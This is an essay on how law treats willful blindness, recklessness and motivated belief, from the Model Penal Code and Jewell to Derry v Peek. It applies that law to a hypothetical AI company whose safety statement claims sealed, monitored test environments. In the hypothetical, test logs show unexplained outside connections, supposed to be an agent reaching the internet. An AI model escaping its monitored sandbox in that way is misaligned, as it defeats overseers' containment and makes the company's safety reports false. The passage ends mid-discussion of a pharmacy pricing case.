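# Willful Blindness, Recklessness and Sincere Belief: How the Law Treats Motivated Ignorance, and What That Means for AI Safety Claims

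## What do knowledge, recklessness and negligence mean in law?

A legal case usually depends on what a person knew, believed or intended at the time, as well as on what they did. Criminal lawyers call this mental element *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Much of civil law, in which one party sues another for money, has an equivalent. For example, someone who sues for fraud has to prove something about the speaker's state of mind as well as that the statement was false.

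This works tolerably well for people who either know a thing or don't, but less well for people who would rather not know. An executive can put off an audit that would settle a worrying question, or find reasons to think a worrying result is harmless. Judges dealt with both habits long before psychologists began to measure them. The habits matter again now because AI companies make public claims about the safety of systems that few outsiders can inspect. Whether courts can tell an overconfident company from a deceitful one depends heavily on how the law defines a few terms.

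### The ladder of mental states

American lawyers take most of their vocabulary for these mental states from the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, completed this model criminal statute in 1962, and it binds nobody until a legislature adopts it. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms, listed here from most to least blameworthy: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* gives the full text of section 2.02(2), which contains the definitions.

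A person acts purposely when the forbidden conduct or result is their "conscious object". To act knowingly, a person need not want the result but must be aware that it is practically certain to follow. If the crime depends on an existing fact, such as whether a suitcase holds drugs, the person must be aware of that fact. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court illustrated the difference between purpose and knowledge with two drivers. One steers at a neighbor he hates, wanting to hit him. The other is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going. He would prefer a clear road, but he knows that the car will run the pedestrian over.

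Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The disregard must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave. A surgeon who tries a dangerous operation on a dying patient knowingly takes a substantial risk, but has a good reason for it, so the risk is justifiable.

The Code defines negligence almost the same way as recklessness, except that the negligent person is not aware of the risk but should be. It still requires a gross deviation, so negligence is harder to prove under the Code than in tort law (the civil law of wrongs such as careless driving), where ordinary carelessness is enough.

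Under strict liability, which the drafters called absolute liability, a court needs no proof of any state of mind. Section 2.05 limits it mostly to "violations", the least serious class of offense, and to statutes outside the code in which the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness can do it by proving knowledge. Under a rule closely related to willful blindness, the Code also counts awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowledge of the fact, unless the person actually believes it doesn't exist.

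Mark Gergen's *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (2018) extends these categories from acts to statements. A speaker knows that a statement is false when practically certain of it, is reckless when consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it is false, and is negligent when unaware of a risk that the speaker should have seen. Deceit, the ordinary civil claim for fraud, usually requires at least recklessness. Gergen takes "practically certain" from the Model Penal Code's rule about results. For existing facts, the Code instead uses "aware" and "high probability", so under the Code a speaker who thinks a claim is very probably false may already count as knowing that it is false.

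### Why awareness carries so much weight

Recklessness differs from negligence only in that the person is aware of the risk. Where a criminal law names no state of mind, section 2.02(3) of the Code requires at least recklessness, so a person who never noticed the risk has not committed the crime.

The Supreme Court reads federal statutes similarly. A jury had convicted Anthony Elonis of making threats on Facebook on the basis that a reasonable person would read his posts as threats, but the Court reversed. The justices said the reasonable-person standard was familiar in tort law but inconsistent with the usual requirement that a criminal have "awareness of some wrongdoing" (Indiana Courts, *Elonis v. US*, 2015). They did not decide whether recklessness would be enough. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that the First Amendment requires at least recklessness for threats.

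The difference between recklessness and knowledge can matter just as much. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, a crime with a ten-year maximum sentence. He faced a fifteen-year minimum instead if his earlier conviction for reckless assault counted as a "violent felony", but the Supreme Court held that it did not. Kagan, writing for four justices in an opinion quoted by The ALI Adviser, reasoned that purpose and knowledge involve "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm", while recklessness and negligence involve too little concern about a risk.

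The usual defense of this ordering is that people should be punished for what they choose, and only someone who sees a danger can choose to go ahead despite it. One objection is that failing to think can itself show how little a person cares. English law followed that reasoning for about twenty years after *R v Caldwell*, a case of the early 1980s in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk could be reckless. The rule was hard on people who could not have seen what was obvious to others. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the flames to burn out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords used the case to overrule *Caldwell* and require actual awareness of the risk.

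But the argument from choice fits children better than it fits a well-advised executive who fails to notice what would be expensive to notice, because people have some control over what they become aware of.

### Not looking, and looking kindly

Motivated ignorance is not knowing something because one had a reason to avoid finding out. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a research review by three behavioral economists, sets two conditions: the person must know that the information is available, and must be someone who would avoid it even if it were free. The second condition is hard to check. A patient who skips an expensive test may be saving money, may dread the answer, or may be using the price as an excuse. One experiment in the review got around this problem by offering participants tests for two herpes viruses and paying them $10 less if they refused to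 learn a result. For the first virus, 5% gave up the money, compared with 16% for the second, which most participants thought was more serious.

People also avoid learning how their choices affect others. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments. About 40% of participants passed up easily available information about the consequences for other people. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters supplied it. We can't infer from these experiments how often company officers do the same, but the results suggest that such avoidance is not rare.

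A motivated belief is one that a person sincerely holds but that the person's wishes have shaped. The person looks at the evidence but explains it away. Golman and colleagues class this as a form of information avoidance. That may be right as psychology, since explaining evidence away and avoiding it both leave the person with the same comfortable belief. For legal purposes, it is better to distinguish them. Someone who avoids information often does something that a lawyer can date and ask about, such as canceling a meeting, whereas someone who interprets it favorably may have had every fact and honestly drawn the wrong conclusion.

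Motivated reasoning is the process behind such beliefs. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. In her account, people with a favored conclusion search memory for facts and rules that support it, try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can find enough evidence. They don't realize that their wish shaped the search, and that a different wish might have led them to justify the opposite. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which negotiators read the file of a lawsuit and were paid to predict the judge's ruling accurately. Those who learned which side they were on before reading were far more biased than those who learned it afterwards, and more often failed to settle.

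Motivated reasoning is harder to detect in one particular person. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses the observational equivalence problem. What people want to be true is often what they already believed, so a lopsided judgment may come from the wish or from the earlier belief. One study it describes measured the two separately and found that both contributed. The person may also be lying, because liars want to look objective too, as *Motivated explanation* points out. A court can't vary the conditions and repeat the test as psychologists can, because it has only one defendant and one set of events.

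### One company, five officers

A hypothetical company trains AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers largely by themselves. In its published safety statement, the company says that it tests its agents in sealed environments under constant monitoring, that it believes this keeps the public safe, and that it will release no model until outside testers clear it. The first is a claim of fact, the second an opinion and the third a promise.

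The company's log contains 6 unexplained outside connections in 400 test runs, or 1.5%. Such a connection could be a logging fault or an agent reaching the internet. Suppose an agent did reach the internet, so the factual claim was false when the company published it. Any one of five officers might have approved the statement.

- Officer A knows that the claim is false.
- Officer B suspects that it is false and cancels the audit that would have settled the matter.
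- Officer C knows that the evidence is thin and speaks with certainty.
- Officer D reads the log and sincerely explains it away, because delay would be costly.
- Officer E investigates with care and is still wrong.

Officer A clearly has knowledge, and clearly only strict liability could reach Officer E. Officer B shows motivated ignorance. Officer C is harder to classify, because C may well believe the claim is true and know only that it has less support than its wording implies. Officer D has a motivated belief. If D's explanation left D with no doubt, D was not conscious of any risk and is negligent at worst, even though D saw a log that would have alarmed a more disinterested reader.

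### Falsity, materiality and puffery

A case about a statement requires both a bad state of mind and a statement that is false or misleading. Checking the claim about sealed environments means comparing its wording with what happened in the test runs. In the plainest sense, an opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it, and a promise is false if the speaker does not intend to keep it.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder votes, the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider the fact important. A hospital thinking of buying the company's agents, or an investor pricing the risk of an accident, would plausibly care whether the test environments leaked, but neither would care if the statement got the number of test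 computers slightly wrong.

Puffery is praise too vague to be true or false, and courts don't expect anyone to rely on it. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, by the consultant Christine Polek (2026), gives the example of Align Technology, a maker of dental aligners, which called China a "great growth market" and its own performance there "tremendous". In 2022, a federal appeals court treated these statements as ordinary corporate optimism. A court would very likely treat "We take safety extremely seriously" the same way, but it should not treat "Sealed environments under constant monitoring" as puffery, since an engineer could check that claim.

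The boundary between puffery and checkable claims is less clear in practice. Investors sued the software company GitLab for overselling its AI, citing among other things its statement that it already had 14 AI features available to customers, which could be checked by counting. A federal court in California dismissed the complaint in August 2025. It found that the statements were either forward-looking or puffery, and that the investors had not adequately shown falsity or intent. Polek suspects that investors take optimistic talk about AI more seriously than courts assume when they apply the puffery doctrine, and points to a study in which share prices rose abnormally after companies' first substantive disclosures about AI. But the study covers substantive disclosures, so it is weak evidence that investors rely on puffery.

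Gergen's deeper complaint is that American courts now tend to require the victim to have reasonably relied on the statement, which lets a swindler escape by arguing that no sensible person would have believed the lie. In England a victim's foolishness is no defense to deceit. Gergen wants American courts to go back to asking whether the speaker intended the victim to rely on the statement. For example, under the present rule, judges dismissed most of the claims by graduates who sued lower-tier law schools over misleading employment statistics, before the graduates could demand documents that might have revealed what the schools' officials had in mind.

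### How sure a court must be

Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil claims only have to be proved more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities in England and the preponderance of the evidence in America. Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between these two, and Gergen says a plaintiff in an American deceit case must meet it to show culpable intent. English civil courts have no middle standard and decide even fraud on the balance of probabilities. Private suits under the main US securities fraud rule also require only a preponderance of the evidence.

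The two higher standards have no official percentages, but a rough number helps illustrate them. Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about Officer D and thinks it 60% likely that D knew the truth and made up the innocent explanation afterwards. D could lose to investors in a federal securities suit, defeat a customer who sues for deceit, and be acquitted in a criminal trial.

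## When does deliberately avoiding knowledge count as knowing?

Officer B could truthfully tell a jury, "I didn't know the claim was false," because B only suspected it was and canceled the audit that would have settled the question. If knowing means being sure, B avoided conviction for any crime that requires knowledge by canceling the audit. English and American courts have resisted that result for more than 150 years by treating some people who avoid knowledge as if they had it. This rule is usually called willful blindness, though judges and scholars also call it willful ignorance, deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance.

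### From English inns to the Mexican border

The doctrine of willful blindness began with *R v Sleep* (1861). English judges quashed an ironmonger's conviction for possessing government copper because the jury had not found either that he knew of the government's mark on it or that he had willfully shut his eyes. A later stock example was the innkeeper who arranges never to enter his back room, where he believes customers are gambling. The idea had reached America by 1882, when, according to the Supreme Court's 2011 history of the doctrine, a federal trial judge called it a "great misapprehension" to think that a man could close his eyes when he pleased and then plead that he saw nothing.

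In the leading American case, a stranger called Ray offered a man named Jewell and his friend $100 in a Tijuana bar to drive a car north across the border. The friend refused because it didn't sound right, but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd empty space, but he looked no further. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, provided that his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

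The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also worried that a stricter rule would give a defense to the many couriers who can honestly testify that they never confirmed what they were carrying.

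The two main reasons are in tension, because the moral argument is needed only if a willfully blind person doesn't know, in the ordinary sense of the word. In that case, a judge who counts the person as knowing because he is equally bad is replacing the mental state that Congress wrote into the statute with another one. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the same court and later a Supreme Court justice, made that objection in dissent. He also thought the jury instruction was wrong even if willful blindness can count as knowledge, because it never required Jewell to be aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. Kennedy's example was a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may purposely carry it home without learning what is inside and still be completely innocent.

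### The exception for actual belief

Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person who is "aware of a high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowing it "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The drafters limited this rule to existing facts, so it could apply to the AI company's claim that its test environments are sealed, but not to a forecast that its models will never hurt anybody.

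The exception applies to Officer D, who came to believe that the environments were sealed. The section does not require that belief to be reasonable or free of self-interest, so D did not "know" that the claim was false. The exception does not cover Officer B, who had no such belief and deliberately left the question open.

In 1975 the federal appeals court in New York reversed a conviction because the trial judge had refused to mention the exception to the jury. The Jewell majority agreed that Jewell's trial judge should have mentioned it, but held that the instruction implied it and that Jewell's lawyer had not objected on that ground. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, still bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite.

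In practice, B's best defense is to claim to be like D: "I canceled the audit because I was sure it would find nothing." Browning thought that someone who was ignorant only because they purposely avoided the truth could hardly also hold a good-faith belief. That is probably right about Jewell, but an audit costs money, and people cancel checks they honestly think are pointless. The cancellation proves little without other evidence of what B suspected.

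The strength of B's suspicion also matters. In *Criminally Ignorant*, the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2019) argues that the Code's rule is both too narrow and too broad. A courier who thinks there is a 30–40% chance of drugs in a suitcase and deliberately doesn't look is willfully ignorant by any ordinary standard, but isn't aware of a "high probability". A courier who puts the chance at 60%, has no feasible way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant "knows" under the Code, although Sarch would call that courier merely reckless. If B put the chance that the claim was false at one in three, section 2.02(7) would not treat B as knowing it was false.

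### What real ostriches do

Most American courts require some form of deliberate avoidance, though the Code's rule does not. The standard illustration of such avoidance comes from a gambling case in the Chicago suburbs.

Nicholas Janis rented a house to a bookmaker, whose illegal betting business took bets there by telephone for about eight months. Prosecutors had to show that Janis knew, when he rented out the house, that it would be used this way. The trial judge gave the "ostrich instruction", which allows jurors to find that a person knew the truth if he strongly suspected it but shut his eyes for fear of learning it. The prosecutors pointed out that Janis had never gone to look at the house, though it was a short way down a side street from the road he drove to work on every day.

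Posner (1990), in *United States v. Giovanetti*, rejected this argument for the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois. He wrote that the ostriches of legend are "not merely careless birds", since they bury their heads so as not to see. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he had done nothing to stop the truth from reaching him. The instruction would have been proper if the house had been on his usual road and he had changed his route to avoid driving past it. Janis got a new trial. Posner accepted, however, that a person can also avoid knowledge without a physical act, by cutting off normal curiosity through an effort of will.

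By this reasoning, an officer who never thinks of commissioning an audit resembles Janis, while an officer who cancels an audit someone else has arranged is more like a person who takes the other road to work.

A person can also avoid knowledge by asking someone who is sure to reassure them. *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (LAW.co, 2026), a Seventh Circuit opinion from August 2026, concerns an Illinois chiropractor who billed Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, for a pain-relief device that staff stuck to patients' ears. She used a code meant for surgical implants. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which had cost her $500 or less. Six employees questioned the code. Musselman wrote to the manufacturer, who sent her to a consultant who worked for his company, and the consultant told her the code was correct.

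The judges held that inquiries like these did not rule out the ostrich instruction. Musselman had been warned that vendors were unreliable on billing, and she never asked Medicare or an independent expert. As the owner, who oversaw the billing herself, she had a "heightened obligation" to ask obvious questions. The judges conceded that avoidance is hard to distinguish from indifference, and they were deferring to a trial judge who had called the decision close. Still, an AI executive who suspects a leak and asks only the team eager to ship the model would probably get little protection from the team's answer.

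### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court first set out a general test for willful blindness in a civil case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer infringed any patent, but didn't tell him it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company.

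SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. Pentalpha said it did not know of the patent until April 1998, when it heard of a related lawsuit. The appeals court had ruled against Pentalpha for showing "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that a patent existed.

The Supreme Court rejected that test for two reasons. A known risk can be quite small, and a person can be indifferent to a risk without making any effort to stay ignorant of it. Under the test that the justices adopted, a defendant must:

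1. subjectively believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists, and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court wanted these requirements to keep willful blindness clearly above recklessness. Pentalpha still lost by eight votes to one. It had copied the fryer because it thought the technology valuable, and its president, who held many American patents, knew that products for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for not telling the attorney about the copying except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

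This test has no separate exception for actual belief. Kennedy, now dissenting on the Supreme Court 35 years after *Jewell*, wrote that a person can see a high probability of infringement and still conclude there is none. That omission is too narrow to matter much for Officer D, who read the log and took no action to avoid it.

Kennedy's main complaint was again that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy. He doubted that the two are always equally bad, and asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. Even if they are, he thought, blameworthiness matters to criminal punishment but not to patent law, which exists to promote useful inventions. He also objected that his colleagues seemed to be approving the doctrine for every federal crime that requires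 knowledge without having heard from criminal defense lawyers. And he thought they didn't need the doctrine in this case, because a jury could infer from Pentalpha's behavior that it actually knew. That last argument is strong on Pentalpha's facts, but it helps less with someone like Jewell, if he really did stop short of finding out.

### Does it matter why someone stayed ignorant?

*Global-Tech* did not resolve one disagreement among the federal appeals courts. Some courts require proof that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if caught, while others require only that the avoidance was deliberate.

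Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car toward Tucson with 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She said she began to suspect drugs only after passing the last exit before a checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over. If that was true, she stayed ignorant for safety, not to have a defense. In *United States v. Heredia*, Kozinski (2007) held for the Ninth Circuit that the jury needed no separate instruction about motive. In his view, a person who fails to investigate because of danger has not *deliberately* avoided the truth, so the existing test already protects her. He also reasoned that a person's motive for leaving a suspicion unconfirmed does not affect how much she already knows.

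Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that Heredia's conviction should stand but would have required proof of motive. He pointed out that FedEx must realize some of its packages contain drugs, yet it doesn't open them because inspection would take time and offend customers. Similarly, a man may suspect that his mother, "a child of the sixties", has marijuana in her suitcase and still decline to search it. Kleinfeld saw no basis in the statute for making criminals of such people. Kozinski answered that a small share of illegal packages doesn't make it highly probable that any one package is illegal, but he had no comparable answer for a son whose suspicion is strong enough.

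Sarch counts the Second, Third, Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits on Kozinski's side and the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh on Kleinfeld's. The First and Fourth have issued conflicting decisions. The disagreement could decide Officer B's case, because B may have canceled the audit to save three weeks, without thinking about a future trial. Prosecutors in Florida (Eleventh Circuit) would have to show that B wanted deniability, but prosecutors in California (Ninth Circuit) would not.

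The motive requirement may be weaker in practice than it sounds. In *United States v. Purvis* (2026), an unpublished Eleventh Circuit decision, a business owner took a $499,900 pandemic loan and spent about $235,000 of it on gambling. He had opened and signed the loan agreement within 32 seconds. The judges recited the requirement that he avoid the facts "in order to have a defense", but they identified no separate evidence of that motive. They treated his evasive answers to an investigator as evidence that he suspected the truth, and his skimming of the agreement as evidence that he avoided it.

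English law makes the motive part of the definition but has no "high probability" threshold. The English scholar Glanville Williams wrote that someone knows if he suspects the truth and deliberately doesn't inquire "because he wishes to remain in ignorance", so not asking can be enough. The House of Lords treated willful blindness as a matter of proof in *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), holding that a court may infer knowledge from evidence that a defendant shut his eyes to the obvious.

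### Is willful ignorance as bad as knowledge?

The moral argument in *Jewell* is known as the equal culpability thesis. It is best stated as the claim that a person who is willfully ignorant of a crucial fact is at least as culpable as someone who knows it and does the same thing in the same circumstances. Sarch rejects the version on which a willfully ignorant person deserves conviction if he is as culpable as *some* person who could be guilty of knowingly committing the same crime. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may know exactly what she is doing and still deserve little blame. A slightly careless accountant might be as culpable as she is, and so would deserve conviction under the version Sarch rejects.

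Treating willful blindness as knowledge seems wrong at first, because the willfully blind person is less sure of doing harm than someone who knows. In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, Simons (2022) argues that willful blindness is recklessness plus a bad reason for not finding out, which makes up for the lower certainty. Scholars disagree about what must be added to recklessness.

Douglas Husak and Craig Callender (1994), much like the Eleventh Circuit, require that the person wanted to stay ignorant in order to escape blame or liability. Even then, they would punish the willfully ignorant less than people who know. Sarch replies that criminal law generally ignores motives when deciding guilt and leaves them to sentencing. In his example, the chief executive of a carmaker suspects that managers are faking emissions tests but turns down an investigation because he would rather spend the money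 on a fancy headquarters. It is hard to see why he should be less to blame than an executive who turned it down on a lawyer's advice.

The legal ethicist David Luban emphasizes what the person would have done with full knowledge, a test that Simons also offers as a rationale for the doctrine. If Jewell would have driven the car anyway, his ignorance made no difference to what he was willing to do. But the test can't be sufficient, because it would also condemn a driver who suspected nothing but would have willingly carried drugs if asked. It is also too lenient on people who avoid the truth because knowing it would stop them. Such people are probably common. In the experiments that Vu and colleagues pooled, participants behaved less generously when they could avoid learning the consequences. Officer B may be one of these people, if B canceled the audit because a bad result would have kept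 B from signing the statement.

Deborah Hellman (2009) holds that the important question is whether the person was justified in staying ignorant. A defense lawyer may have good reason not to ask whether a client is guilty, because of the role the legal system gives defense lawyers. This view has difficulty with choices that are only slightly unjustified. Sarch imagines a drug company that skips a study of the risk to a few patients because the delay would keep a valuable medicine from many others. Even if the company should have done the study, skipping it is not as bad as selling the drug knowing that it will seriously harm those few patients.

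Gideon Yaffe (2018) uses a simple formal model to argue that people who don't inquire can show the same disregard for others as people who act knowingly. The following numbers, which are not Yaffe's, illustrate how the argument might work and where it might fail. Suppose publishing the safety statement now is worth 10 to Officer B, B thinks the claim is 60% likely to be false, and an audit would cost 3. Let *h* be the weight B gives to the harm a false claim would do to others.

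- Publishing without the audit is worth 10 − 0.6*h* to B.
- Doing the audit, and publishing only if the claim proves true, is worth 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1.

So B skips the audit whenever *h* is below 15, while somebody who publishes a claim they know is false must have an *h* below 10. If the audit were free, B would skip it only if *h* were below 10, and so would care as little about others as the liar does. But because the audit costs something, B would also skip it with an *h* of 12, and at that level B would never publish a known falsehood. Equal culpability therefore holds best when finding out takes little money or effort, as it did with Pentalpha's attorney but might not with a long safety audit.

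Sarch's own answer is that people who suspect their conduct may be criminal have a duty to take reasonable steps to find out before going ahead. A person who deliberately doesn't adds a second failure to the recklessness, and if that failure is serious enough, the two together can be as bad as knowledge. This handles the earlier examples fairly well, since the duty can depend on how burdensome the inquiry would be, how much harm is at stake and what the person's job is. But it is directly open to Kleinfeld's objection that a criminal duty to investigate other people's wrongdoing is a novelty. That objection seems right about the son with the suitcase but much less persuasive about an officer who is about to tell the public that a product is safe, because the officer is checking the truth of his or her own statement.

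Even if the moral argument is sound, it does not answer Kennedy's point about who makes the law. Sarch would let one mental state substitute for another only when it involves the same type and degree of culpability that the legislature had in mind. Where judges lack the authority to make that substitution, he thinks legislatures should write it into statutes. Minnesota has done so for environmental crimes by letting prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that a person took "affirmative steps" to shield himself from information.

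Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but wants courts to narrow it sharply or, preferably, suspend it until research shows they can apply it accurately. NACDL, the American association of criminal defense lawyers, complains that prosecutors usually ask for the instruction when their evidence of knowledge is weak. These worries get some support from the equal culpability debate, in which most scholars think that only some willfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know. Jurors in most circuits hear a two-part test that doesn't separate those people from less culpable ones.

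### Could the law reach Officer D?

Sarch would extend this reasoning to people who never set out to be ignorant. He argues that repeatedly and recklessly preserving one's ignorance can also substitute for knowledge, if it is equally culpable. For example, an executive might realize that unread incident reports could reveal something serious and intend to read them, but put other work first every week. The executive doesn't want to be ignorant but knowingly risks remaining so.

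Sarch's proposal would not change the result for Officer D as described, who read the evidence and had no doubt. It could matter if D had explained away several earlier logs and realized that reviewing them alone, under deadline, might be hiding a real problem. D would then have consciously risked staying ignorant, and a bad enough record of taking that risk could count as knowledge that the claim was false. Section 2.02(7) as it stands would still protect D, because D actually believed the claim.

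A second proposal, from Sarch, is closer to D's case. Sarch describes a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy. Because of that dislike, the host forgets that the salad dressing might contain seafood and serves it without checking. Current law treats the host as only negligent, but Sarch would treat some serious cases of this kind as recklessness. D still could not be convicted of a crime that requires knowledge, but could face a claim for deceit, which usually requires only recklessness.

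The host's case doesn't match D's exactly, because the host never considers the danger, while D considered and rejected it. The proposal would also mean blaming people as reckless for risks they did not consciously choose to take. And a jury would have to decide that D read the log as innocent because D wanted to avoid delay, when an officer who simply trusted the engineers might have read it the same way.

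## When is a statement fraudulent if its maker partly believed it?

Someone who loses money by trusting a false statement can sue its maker for deceit. In *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), the Nebraska Supreme Court took the usual requirements from Prosser and Keeton, a standard American textbook: a false representation, knowledge or belief that it is false, an intention that the victim act on it, justifiable reliance, and resulting damage. The second requirement, called scienter, is hard to apply because people often partly believe what they say. For example, an officer may announce that the company's test environments are sealed while thinking it 70% likely that they are.

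### The Plymouth trams

The modern rule comes from a case about the prospectus for a tramway in the west of England. In 1882 Parliament passed an act that let the company run its carriages by animal power or, with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, by steam. In their prospectus, the directors told investors that "the company has the right to use steam or mechanical motive power" and left out the condition. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused its consent except on certain stretches of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued five directors.

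In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the trial judge believed the directors and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief, but the House of Lords ruled in their favour. Lord Herschell held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He thought the third was only an example of the second, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. An honest belief therefore defeats a claim of fraud, however carelessly the speaker formed it. Motive is irrelevant, so a lie told with kind intentions is still fraud.

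Most of the directors had known about the condition. Wilde, a barrister, thought the Board had practically consented already by not objecting to the plans. Derry said he did not think about the need for consent when the prospectus came out. Four of the five directors, all except Wilde, had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, and Lord Bramwell admitted that being safe from loss might have made them less careful about the truth, which is close to what psychologists now call motivated reasoning. Herschell was reassured that Wilde, who had taken nothing, had agreed to the same statement. That comparison was sensible, but it relied on only one person. Even if the money had shaped the other four directors' beliefs, Herschell's rule would have protected them as long as the beliefs were sincere.

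Prosser and Keeton call the Lords' view of the evidence "extremely charitable". But Herschell thought courts could reject a director's sworn evidence. A belief with no reasonable foundation may be one that nobody really held, and he would have treated anyone who had "shut his eyes to the facts", including Officer B, as no better than a liar. He also saw good reasons to make careless prospectuses unlawful, but thought only Parliament could do it. Parliament did so the next year, in the Directors Liability Act 1890.

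### More confidence than the evidence supports

American courts often follow the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute summarizes the common law. Section 526 of the Second Restatement of Torts sets out three kinds of scienter, and section 10 of the Third Restatement's volume on economic harm repeats them. Under the rule, which Gergen quotes, a speaker has scienter if he:

- knows or believes that the statement is untrue,
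- knows that he is less sure of it than his words suggest, or
- knows that he has weaker grounds for it than his words suggest.

The last two alternatives cover Officer C, who has told no plain lie. Suppose C is the officer who thinks it 70% likely that the environments are sealed. The second alternative applies because "we test our agents in sealed environments" implies much more than 70% confidence, and C knows it. C does believe the claim in the loose way that people believe it won't rain, but that isn't enough under this alternative, even if a lawyer could argue that it is the honest belief Herschell had in mind. The third alternative would cover C even if C were privately certain, because the statement implies that somebody has checked, and C knows how little checking there has been.

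An Illinois house sale shows how a speaker can misrepresent the basis for a claim. According to the buyers, a real estate agent told them that the builder was "one of the best in the area", although she knew that he had never built anything before. She was also his wife's aunt, which she didn't mention. One side of the house turned out to be at least 13 inches higher than the other. The Illinois Appellate Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that her praise could imply that she knew facts to justify it. (Securities law has its own version of this rule for opinions.)

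People can disagree about how much confidence a statement implies, and no court has put a percentage on it. C could have avoided the problem by writing "we believe our environments are sealed, but we have not yet explained six outside connections". A rule that encourages that sentence over the one C published seems like a good rule for safety claims.

As Gergen points out, all three alternatives require the speaker to be aware of how the statement is false or misleading. Officer D explained the log away, had no remaining doubt, and thought the evidence was good enough. D therefore did not knowingly misstate the facts, D's own confidence, or the evidence behind it, so the statement is not fraudulent under any of the three.

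In practice, D is less certain to escape liability, because jurors may infer that a speaker must have known how little he knew. Prosser and Keeton say this gives courts some leeway to hold people to something like a standard of reasonableness. In the Nebraska case, the seller, Orlene Adams, answered "Absolutely not" when a buyer asked about water elsewhere in her basement. Water had rotted the wood behind the paneling, but Adams said she had believed the problem was fixed. The Nebraska Supreme Court insisted that scienter is about the speaker's belief, but added that a buyer may recover if a reasonable person in the seller's position could not honestly have believed the statement. Taken literally, that comes close to the view that the Lords rejected in *Derry*, and it might make D liable.

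### An innocent reading that nobody held

A company may also argue that its statement was true under some reasonable reading, whatever its officers thought at the time. That defense succeeded for a while in a dispute about drug prices. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for poorer Americans, often pay a pharmacy no more than its "usual and customary" price. After Walmart began selling many drugs for $4 in 2006, the SuperValu and Safeway chains offered to match competitors' prices but kept reporting their higher retail prices when seeking reimbursement.

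Whistleblowers sued SuperValu and Safeway under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. They had evidence that Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108. In emails, SuperValu executives called their discount program a "stealthy approach". The Seventh Circuit ruled for the pharmacies because somebody in their position could reasonably have thought "usual and customary" meant the retail price. Under that reasoning, it didn't matter whether anyone at the companies actually thought so.

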